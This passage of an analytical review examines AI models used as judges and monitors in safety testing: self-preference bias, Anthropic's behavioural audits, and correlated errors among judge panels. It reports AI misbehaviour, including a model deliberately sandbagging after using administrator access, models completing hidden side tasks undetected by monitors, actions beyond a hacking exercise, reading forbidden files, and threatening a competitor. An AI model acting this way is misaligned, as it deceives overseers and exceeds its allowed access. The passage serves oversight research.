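Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is also related to two of the counsellor models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4, so it is not a neutral second judge for them. For three of the eight models, including Gemma 4, the comparison used fewer than 70 replies, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 points.

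Lee and colleagues also had two experts label 100 dialogues. GPT-4o-mini agreed with one expert on 86.8% of the usable cases and with the other on 80.0%. Most of the dialogues were harmful, so much of this agreement would be expected by chance, and the kappas were only 0.33 and 0.39. GPT-4o-mini still did somewhat better than chance, so the weak agreement between the judges could come mostly from the second judge's errors.

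A more useful check compares how often each judge flags each model, after adjusting for the judge's usual strictness. *VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models that play criminals in a simulation, does this with four judges and eight models. Five of the 32 combinations paired a judge with a model from its own developer, and the adjusted flag rates for all five fell within the range of the other 27. This is better evidence than a rate of agreement, but the range is a generous standard, because the judges in all five pairs could have been somewhat lenient towards their own developer's models and still fallen within it.

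### Checks that include human labels

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. A safe reply would acknowledge that information was missing or ask for it. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50 conversations and then judged all 200 replies.

GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge overall, and adjusting for this reduced the gap from 16 points to 11. Across all four models, having the same developer as the judge raised the log-odds of approval by 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.56. GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it was the only judge, but the other three judges ranked it third.

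Three doctors, Afrasyab and two independent ones, labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The stricter independent doctor approved 52%, and all four judges approved between 14 and 32 percentage points more. Only GPT-5.5 approved clearly more than the more lenient independent doctor, who approved 70%.

All four judges approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter doctor rejected about eight of these and the more lenient doctor rejected about five. Swapping one judge for another could not have revealed the problem, because all four gave the same verdict. But the doctors disagreed with each other on 26% of replies, so some of these cases were debatable. Some of the shortened messages could also still be answered safely. Fifty labels spread over four models are too few to check against the doctors' verdicts how lenient each judge is towards its own replies.

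*aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) reports a much larger effect in conversations about mental health and companionship. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote 1,000 messages per family, and one judge from each family scored all 3,000 from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own family's messages an average of 4.14, compared with 3.16 from the other two judges. Keeman and Keeman call this 0.99 difference a self-preference premium.

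More than half of the extra points Gemini gave its own family appear to reflect general leniency. The published averages imply that it also scored the other families' messages about 0.56 points higher than the other two judges did, which leaves roughly 0.4 points specific to its own family. The same correction changes Claude Sonnet 4.6's result from apparent self-criticism to relative leniency toward its own family, because it scored that family's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did but scored the other families' messages about 0.9 points lower.

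That does not establish that Claude favours its family, because even a strict judge would have had little to mark down if Claude's messages were mostly near the top of the scale. Ansari and colleagues raise a related problem with medical answers. Half a point from a generous judge does not mean the same as half a point from a strict one, so they used ranks for their main analysis.

A psychologist also scored 173 of the messages. All three judges tended to give warm but empty replies high marks for empathy, and in the largest disagreements they gave 4 or 5 where the psychologist gave 1 or 2. They agreed with the psychologist much better on whether a message involved a crisis. These comparisons depend on one psychologist, who helped design the test and works for Keeman and Keeman's company, which has released its own judge.

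### Why the effects look smaller than in quality comparisons

A bias of a few percentage points seems minor beside some earlier results, such as GPT-5 passing its own failed programs 20 times as often as unrelated models' failures, partly because the units differ. On the log-odds scale, the estimated bias was 0.35 in both CAREBench and Afrasyab's study, and 0.37 in the four-family experiment on answer quality. Estimates from different regressions are only roughly comparable, but these give no sign that judges were less biased about safety than about answer quality.

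The same bias affects quality comparisons more than separate pass-or-fail verdicts. A change of 0.35 in log-odds moves an even choice between two answers by about 9 percentage points, but a 7% failure rate by only 2. Quality comparisons are often between answers of similar merit, so a slight preference decides the winner. A slight preference changes a pass-or-fail verdict only when the response is near the threshold, and many responses are clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

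Explicit criteria may also leave less room for a judge's own taste. The judges in AURA-Eval received a description of the risk, and those in CAREBench saw similar responses that people had already labelled. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), two judges that followed a detailed marking scheme showed no preference for their own answers, but this is weak evidence because there was only one model from each family. Criteria also don't protect completely against this bias. Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B overestimated its own score by nearly 11 points on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against specific criteria.

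Panels reduce the effect further because each judge contributes only part of the score. In *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, a judge's bonus of about 0.03 points for models from its own developer raised the average of three judges by only about 0.01. The size of the reduction depends on how the judges are weighted. CAREBench gives Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 70%, so a score of 2 from Opus makes a response fail regardless of the other scores. If Opus gives a 1, the response fails only if GPT-5.4 gives at least a 4, or a 3 together with a 5 from Gemini. Leniency by Opus towards its own responses would therefore affect the final score almost in full. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues chose these weights because they matched human labels better than equal weights did, with a kappa of 0.55 instead of 0.50, but they also leave the score more exposed to a single judge's bias.

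## How developers use their own models to assess new ones

A company testing an unreleased model often uses its own earlier models as judges, and occasionally the new model itself, whereas the builders of a public benchmark can choose judges from several developers. The company publishes the results in a *system card*, a long report released with the model that describes how it was tested.

A system card is more like a doctor's case report than an experiment. The company picks the tests, runs the graders and decides what to publish, and it rarely includes the comparison needed to explain a result. But the company can describe internal events that no outsider could observe, including how it chose its graders.

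### One model investigates, another grades

Anthropic does much of its safety testing through an *automated behavioural audit*. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners because of its hacking skills, describes the procedure. An *investigator* model receives one of about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them written by hand, and acts it out with the *target*, the model under test. The investigator writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls. It can also rewind a conversation and try another approach, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. In some sessions the target uses real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then reads the record and scores it on several dozen qualities, such as deceiving the user, helping with fraud or using tools recklessly.

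Each model went through 2,300 sessions in April 2026. By September the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. The judge scores nearly every conversation on every quality, so a chat about personal finance also gets a score for sexual content. Anthropic therefore considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, so a judge's partiality matters more than its general strictness. A judge equally lenient towards all Claude models will not change their order, but one lenient only towards itself might.

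Anthropic has released Petri, an open-source tool that runs similar audits with a smaller, public set of scenarios. The company keeps its full internal collection private so that future models do not train on the scenarios and learn to recognise the tests. This is a sensible precaution, but it prevents outsiders from repeating the main audit.

Anthropic uses the scores to support its claims about safety. In July 2026 it described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on this audit. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the alignment assessment as one of four reasons to think the company's models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive faults that nobody has noticed.

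Most of the graders in the two system cards were close relatives of the model under test.

| Check | Model under test | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural audit, April | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
| Petri comparison, April | Early Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 |
| Search for deliberate underperformance, April | Mythos Preview | Sonnet 4.6, then a researcher |
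| Behavioural audit, September | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 |
| Search for cheating during training, September | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.8 |

### Letting a model help to grade itself

A model can influence its own assessment before any grading starts. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that ran the model's own evaluations, and acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could tamper with the tools meant to measure it. This risk applies even to tests graded by a program, because a model that debugs the software running them could affect the results.

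Before April 2026, Anthropic always used an earlier model as the investigator, to reduce the risk of a model grading its own outputs favourably. It changed this practice because Mythos Preview was a far better investigator than its predecessors, drawing out more surprising and worrying behaviour in more realistic scenarios. Anthropic ran the audit once with a version of Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview in both roles, then published the average scores.

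The two runs differed in their details but agreed on how the models compared, and Anthropic saw no sign that either judge favoured itself. There was no quality on which Mythos Preview did significantly worse than an older model in one run and significantly better in the other. This is meaningful evidence against a strong bias, because Opus 4.6 was both a judge and one of the older models being compared. If each judge had strongly favoured itself, the two runs should have given opposite results. But the test would have missed a moderate bias, because a bias can reverse a result only if it is larger than the real difference between the models, and Anthropic describes many of Mythos Preview's improvements as large.

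The design also changed the investigator and the judge together, so their effects could cancel out. Suppose that, with Opus 4.6 in both roles, an older model gets a misbehaviour score of 2.5 and the new model gets 2.0. A more skilful investigator would draw out more misbehaviour, and a fair judge would then give scores of 3.1 and 2.6. If the new model, as judge, takes 0.6 off its own score, it gets 2.0 again. Its score is unchanged and both runs rank it first, but its leniency towards itself has increased its lead from 0.5 points to 1.1. Anthropic could separate the two effects by having each judge score the transcripts from both investigators. The transcripts already exist, so this would require only more grading.

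A later episode supports Anthropic's argument that weak investigators miss too much. While training Mythos 5.1, the company discovered through manual review that some computer-use exercises rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then examined all its computer-use exercises and found that around half either encouraged cheating or left obvious room for it. Anthropic had tested new exercises before using them, but with older models that could not find some of the loopholes. It has since found that weaker models catch more of them with more computing time and better instructions, so the trade-off between a capable investigator and an independent one may be smaller than it seemed in April.

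For Mythos 5.1, the company went back to using an earlier model, Mythos 5. It judged every session, and the investigators were Mythos 5 and a version of it trained without the usual refusals. Mythos 5 was also in the comparison, and it gave both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 better overall scores than itself. Those scores are hard to reconcile with strong self-preference, although an impartial judge might have scored Mythos 5 even worse. They provide little evidence about family preference, because every model in the comparison came from Anthropic.

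### Changing the name on a transcript

Anthropic also tested whether models judge an agent's actions more leniently when told that the agent is Claude, because it was concerned that Claude might collude with a model it recognised as itself or a related model. A small Haiku-class model produced records of an agent at work, some of which included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. Each tested model read that either Claude or another company's model had produced the records, then scored their safety on a ten-point scale. Anthropic measured bias as how much more lenient the score was under the Claude label.

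| Grader | Extra leniency under the Claude label |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the instructions reminded it that it was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Early version of Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significantly different from zero |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points, a clear effect |

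The result for Mythos Preview comes from an earlier version than the one partners received. The last row comes from the September card, in which Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the first model since Claude Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. Mythos 5, the judge in the September audit, therefore showed no clear bias. Since the bias disappeared after Opus 4.7 and returned several models later, a good result for one judge does not show that its successor will also do well.

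An average bias of 0.1 points may be negligible, but it could also come from a few large errors. The average would be the same if a judge moved one record in 50 by five points and left the others unchanged. For a check meant to catch rare dangerous actions, the number of records that move from unacceptable to acceptable would be more informative than the average.

The test measures only the effect of the label. Suppose that a judge's score for a record $x$ is the sum of the merit it sees, $m(x)$, a bonus for familiar style, $f(x)$, and a bonus for the Claude label, $\ell$. The difference between the two conditions is then

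$$[m(x)+f(x)+\ell]-[m(x)+f(x)]=\ell$$

The same record appears under both labels, so the bonus for familiar style cancels out. Any error the judge misses also cancels out, because the judge misses it both times. Anthropic intended this, and used a separate model to write the records so that a grader's ability to recognise its own work would not affect the result. But the largest effects in the four-family experiment and the tests on failed programs appeared without any labels. Khullar and colleagues found in 2026 that stating authorship does not by itself produce leniency, so a judge could pass a labelling test and still favour its own work for other reasons.

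Anthropic could cover more of the problem by taking records from several developers' models, removing the names, and comparing how often Claude and outside judges pass records that are equally unacceptable.

### Scores from three providers' models

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with other companies' models using Petri and a more varied set of graders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 conducted 362 investigations of each model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 then scored every transcript on six qualities, including misaligned behaviour, cooperation with misuse and flattery. Mythos Preview's scores for safety and healthy treatment of users were consistently at or near the best.

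This is stronger evidence than the internal audit, because two of the three scorers had no connection with Anthropic. Averaging also reduces the effect of favouritism, as on other panels. If each scorer favoured models from its own developer by the same amount, comparisons among Claude, Gemini and GPT models would stay fair, but a model from a fourth developer would be at a disadvantage. Each scorer's separate results would show any such pattern, but the card's chart shows only the average.

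The comparison used a significantly earlier version of Mythos Preview, which did worse on Anthropic's internal measures than the final one. That probably made the comparison conservative. The outside scorers never graded the final model, so the evidence for the later improvements came largely from Claude judges. Judges from three companies may also overlook the same problems.

### When the right answer is known

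Several checks in the system cards provide better evidence about the graders, because people read the transcripts or the researchers already knew that the model was misbehaving.

In one assessment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test) in 1,000 records of Mythos Preview and a variant without safety training. It flagged 20, and a researcher read all of them. Most were something else, such as late refusals or attempts to trick the scoring program. In the one possible case of sandbagging, Mythos Preview had used administrator access to find the answers to its task. It could have submitted nearly perfect predictions, but reasoned that they would look suspicious and chose a worse set.

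Reading only the flagged records reveals false alarms but not misses. If someone had read 150 randomly chosen unflagged records and found nothing, Anthropic could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of all the unflagged records contained similar behaviour.

Tests with planted misbehaviour do reveal what monitors miss. In SHADE-Arena, researchers instruct a model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. An attempt succeeds if the model completes the side task without raising the monitor's suspicion. In April, with Opus 4.6 as the monitor, Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4% to 5% of attempts. In September, Anthropic used the newer Opus 4.8 as the monitor and automatically searched for the instructions that best helped models avoid detection. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 then both succeeded in about 16% to 17% of attempts, even when the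 monitor could read their reasoning. Mythos Preview had not changed, so its lower rate in April reflected an easier test.

In a second test, LinuxArena, models did system administration on real Linux machines. Without extended reasoning, Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful side task in about half of its attempts, and did so undetected in about 22% of all attempts. The monitor, which used the same instructions that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal traffic, therefore missed more than two in five of the completed side tasks.

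These rates come from models told to hide what they were doing, with instructions optimised for that purpose, so they do not predict ordinary behaviour. They show how much a related grader can miss when a capable model tries to deceive it. No monitor from another company was run on the same attempts, so it is unclear whether the relationship between grader and model contributed to the misses. Running such a monitor on them would directly test whether a Claude monitor has particular trouble with Claude.

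Some of the company's other tests don't use a judge. In a test of attacks hidden in web pages, for instance, a program checks whether each attack worked. The behavioural audit needs a judge because deception and recklessness rarely leave such clear evidence.

### Claude as a reviewer of the report

Anthropic also asks Claude to check the company's written conclusions. It gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment section for Mythos 5.1, along with access to many of its internal discussion channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate and unusually candid, but criticised its selection of material. It said that staff had grouped one reported incident with two similar observations that the draft did not describe separately, and that the list of the audit's blind spots left out some that staff had discussed.

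Anthropic published the review with a reply. The company needed a third party's permission to describe the two observations. The main blind spot left out was behaviour too rare for any feasible audit to measure, which Anthropic considered a limit of all such testing. Publishing the criticisms is useful, and few human reviewers could search so much internal discussion. Anthropic calls the review an experimental source of additional assurance. The August risk report contains a similar review by Claude.

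Mythos 5 wrote that it was not the model under assessment, but it was closely involved because it had also judged the audit on which much of the draft relied. If it failed to detect some kind of misconduct as a judge, it would probably have failed to detect it again as a reviewer. Comparing the draft with internal discussions can reveal a concern that staff left out only if someone at the company had raised it.

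### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a serious problem with Mythos 5 during a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The institute had given the model real internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards, which made misbehaviour more likely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

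Another outside partner found a milder problem in Fable 5.1, the general-release version of Mythos 5.1. In one of thousands of trials, the model used a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same on the same test.

Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught these cases and its own evaluations did not. After the disclosures about cybersecurity tests, it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from very low to low. It also added measures of self-serving reasoning and of attempts to escape a test environment. Mythos 5.1 did better on these than Mythos 5, which was also the judge.

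The internal audit probably missed these problems more because of gaps in its tests than because of favouritism. The company lists seven blind spots, including very long tasks, work with several models at once, and tasks that are impossible without breaking out of the test environment. Replacing the Claude judge with an unrelated one would not have closed these gaps, because a judge can only grade situations that the investigator stages. The outside testers helped by bringing different tasks.

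Andon Labs had an earlier version of Mythos Preview run a simulated vending business in competition with two older Claude models. Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Anthropic called the finding a valuable primary source of evidence because its own testing of competition between models was limited, and it regretted that Andon Labs had not been able to test the final version.

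Outside testers make mistakes too. Gray Swan, a security company whose automated attacker Anthropic uses, found that some results it had supplied for earlier system cards were mislabeled. Models had used extended reasoning in runs marked as having none.

### How independent an outside review is

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, regularly examines Anthropic's models and has reviewed the company's reports, including one on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work. METR (2026) assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research. Its main evidence was material from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own.

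Anthropic did not pay for this work, which removes one conflict of interest. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The system card cites METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if METR had gathered most of the evidence itself, because an error in Anthropic's data could affect both conclusions.

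For the next model, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied more on its own work. It judged the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results, based mainly on information from Anthropic and a test in which models try to train a small language model quickly. METR also points readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information. But these reviews cover the model's ability to do research and do not check whether a Claude judge graded the behavioural audit correctly.

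Even with a perfect judge, an audit can fail if the target model behaves better because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes figures on this from the card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, a model judge found internal signs that the model regarded the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. cheema credits Anthropic for measuring this, but objects that the card offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount a good audit score. The 43% figure also needs checking, because it comes from a model judge.

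Even an accurate score does not determine whether a model is safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by overall impression whether a risk has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, and tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low. But he complains that nobody outside the company knows what result on the biology tests would have changed its decision. Setting a limit in advance would make it harder for a company to explain away an unwelcome score, whichever model produced it.

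*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google on transparency and verifiability. Such a review can identify missing information, but it does not test the models or regrade their transcripts.

### Competitors and auditors as checkers

Competing companies have the skill to test each other's models and little reason to be lenient. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on models the other had already released, and published the results. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned overall as its own models, which would not be expected if it were simply favoring its own.

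An exchange brings in new scenarios and new staff, but it does not automatically prevent judges from grading models they are related to. If a company uses its own model to grade both its own outputs and a rival's, any preference the judge has for its own model family works against the rival. It would be fairest for both companies' judges to score all the transcripts. Exchanges limited to released models also happen too late to influence the decision to release them.

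Professional auditors could examine a model earlier. But an auditor who only checked that a company followed its own procedures would accept whichever judge model the company chose. To test the judge, auditors would need complete transcripts, including those it passed. They could then read a random sample, have an unrelated model grade the rest, and add scenarios the company had not seen.

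## How often models from different developers make the same mistakes

An auditor who regrades a company's transcripts with another developer's model relies on that model to make different mistakes from the company's own. The second model may well have no family preference, which the crossed panel of judges measured, and still miss the same errors. Several research teams have measured how much the mistakes of different developers' models overlap.

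### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA, short for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It starts from the probability that two models would pick the same option on a multiple-choice question if each chose at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over a set of questions $D$:

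$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{o}p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x)$$

Next comes the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and each question has $k$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{k-1},\qquad \kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

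The first term covers questions that both models get right, and the second covers wrong answers that match by chance. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1. Suppose two models are certain of every answer and each gets 80% of four-option questions right. Unrelated models with this accuracy would agree on about 65% of the questions. If these two agree on 80%, their score is 0.42.

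Goel and colleagues used the measure to test nine judges on answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions. The judges marked free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, which gave their accuracy and their similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but with accuracy held constant it was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the small Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%.

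The paper compares this to job interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. The same result could occur if the judge and the model it grades are unable to solve the same problems, because a judge without an answer key will tend to pass the wrong answers it would have given itself.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, then measured how similar each model was to those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions seemed to explain little of the rise. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but another capable model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. The evidence is correlational, covers only multiple-choice questions and predates the current generation of models.

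### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They did this for every pair of models on two leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and one by Stanford University, then used a regression to estimate what made pairs agree more.

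| | Hugging Face | Stanford (Helm) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement observed | 42.3% | 60.0% |
| Extra agreement, same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement, same architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Extra agreement, both models one standard deviation above average accuracy | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

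On Helm, high accuracy was associated with a much larger increase in agreement between models than sharing a developer was. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer or architecture mattered more, but typical pairs that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, three times the random rate.

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make two models appear to share an error when both are right. But if two models choose the same wrong option, one is a poor check on the other, whatever made that option plausible.

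On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, an unusually high rate. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but agreement that close is hard to explain without a common origin. Someone who used one to check the other would have gained almost nothing from their having different developers.

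Newer models are also only slightly more likely to share errors with models in their own family than with models in other families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen measured the correlation between models' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the models fail on exactly the same questions. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the correlation averaged 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder benchmark, it was 0.40 within families and 0.38 across them.

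Models' errors are even more alike in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, which may have used more predictable questions. Surprising events raise the correlation because they make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the true difference between models and people may be smaller.

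### Multiple-choice and free answers

These rates seem to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. Suppose one model is consistently wrong on 100 questions and a second model gets 60 of them right. On the other 40, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first on 16 questions, and on 10 of those it does so in every sample. Kim and colleagues' measure would give 16 of the 40 questions both models got wrong, or 40%, while Tan and colleagues' would give 10 of the first model's 100 errors, or 10%.

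Question format also affects how often models make the same mistakes. Two models that are both wrong are less likely to give the same answer in free text, because a multiple-choice question might offer three wrong answers while a question about a date has hundreds. But free text also makes it more likely that both are wrong. Chen gave the same models 79 graduate-level science questions with and without the answer options. With the options, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without them, all the models failed on the same 10 questions, or 12.7% (95% interval 6.2% to 22.0%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. When there are only a few options, at least one model in a large group will usually guess the right one. Five language models graded the free-text answers, so the 12.7% estimate depends partly on judges that may share errors themselves.

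A judge model can also approve a wrong answer that it would never generate, if it lacks the information needed to reject that answer. The 9.6% overlap therefore probably understates how many of Qwen's consistent errors the Llama model would approve as a judge.

A different model can still help find errors. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that comparing Llama-3-70B's trivia answers with a weaker model's improved error detection. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the problems that models reported in repeated reviews of the same material. Two reviews by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. The paper cautions that the gap could also arise if some models report more problems than others.

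### When one model trains on another's text

Many developers train new models on text that an existing model wrote, which can pass that model's tendencies on to another company's product. Li and colleagues use the term *preference leakage* for the resulting bias, in which a model acting as a judge favours models trained on its own outputs or those of a closely related model. To measure it, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the Mistral copies against each other.

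The score compares a student's win rate when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under both teachers in a pair. If each of two students wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other's, each student's average is 50% and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. The table gives the average scores on two benchmarks when GPT-4o and Gemini, or models related to them, were the judges.

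| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the student was never trained on the judge's text, only on text from a model that had been. The bias was still almost as strong as in the first row. All the students were Mistral models, so a comparison by developer would classify every student as unrelated to its judge.

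Leakage did not appear in every pair. The score for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was −0.1%. That could mean neither judge favoured its own student, but two judges with the same preferences would also score close to zero, because the measure detects only differences between them.

Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, and the judges did about as well as guessing. A small classifier trained for the task could tell the three students' answers apart 82% of the time. A judge may therefore favour a model's writing without recognising it. Bias rose steadily with the share of training text that came from the teacher, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Much of the bias seems to come from surface features. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0% in a follow-up test with a newer Gemini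 judge.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A common response to biased judges is to use several and take a vote. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose $n$ judges have the same error rate, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of judges has error correlation $r$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

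For $m$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Five judges whose errors correlate at $r = 0.6$ are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 1.7 here.

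| Error correlation | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 1,000 pairs of sentences, each model had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1% of cases.

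Choosing judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60. A panel of seven, with the most accurate judge from each developer, was equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes.

Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so the models may sometimes have agreed on a reasonable reading that a narrow majority of people rejected. This would inflate the correlation but doesn't account for most of it. On sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two replies. By the same formula, simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on Kohli's three sets of language questions.

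Accounting for correlated errors can make predictions of a panel's accuracy much more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this with homogeneous juries on two benchmarks. Compared with assuming independent errors, allowing for correlation reduced the typical prediction error from 7.8 to 0.8 percentage points on one benchmark and from 9.3 to 0.4 on the other.

Chen proves that, with three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three judges label outputs as safe or unsafe, and the outputs fall into four equally common groups, A to D. In one panel, all three judges are wrong on A, and a different single judge is wrong on each of B, C and D. In another panel, no judge is wrong on A, and a different pair of judges is wrong on each of B, C and D. In both panels, each judge is wrong on half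 the outputs and the errors of any two judges are uncorrelated, but all three judges fail together on a quarter of the outputs in the first panel and on none in the second.

In both panels, every judge is wrong half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero, so the formula counts three full votes. But the majority is right on 75% of outputs in the first panel and only 25% in the second. Unanimous verdicts are always wrong in the first panel and always right in the second. A developer therefore can't work out from pairwise correlations how far to trust unanimous approval.

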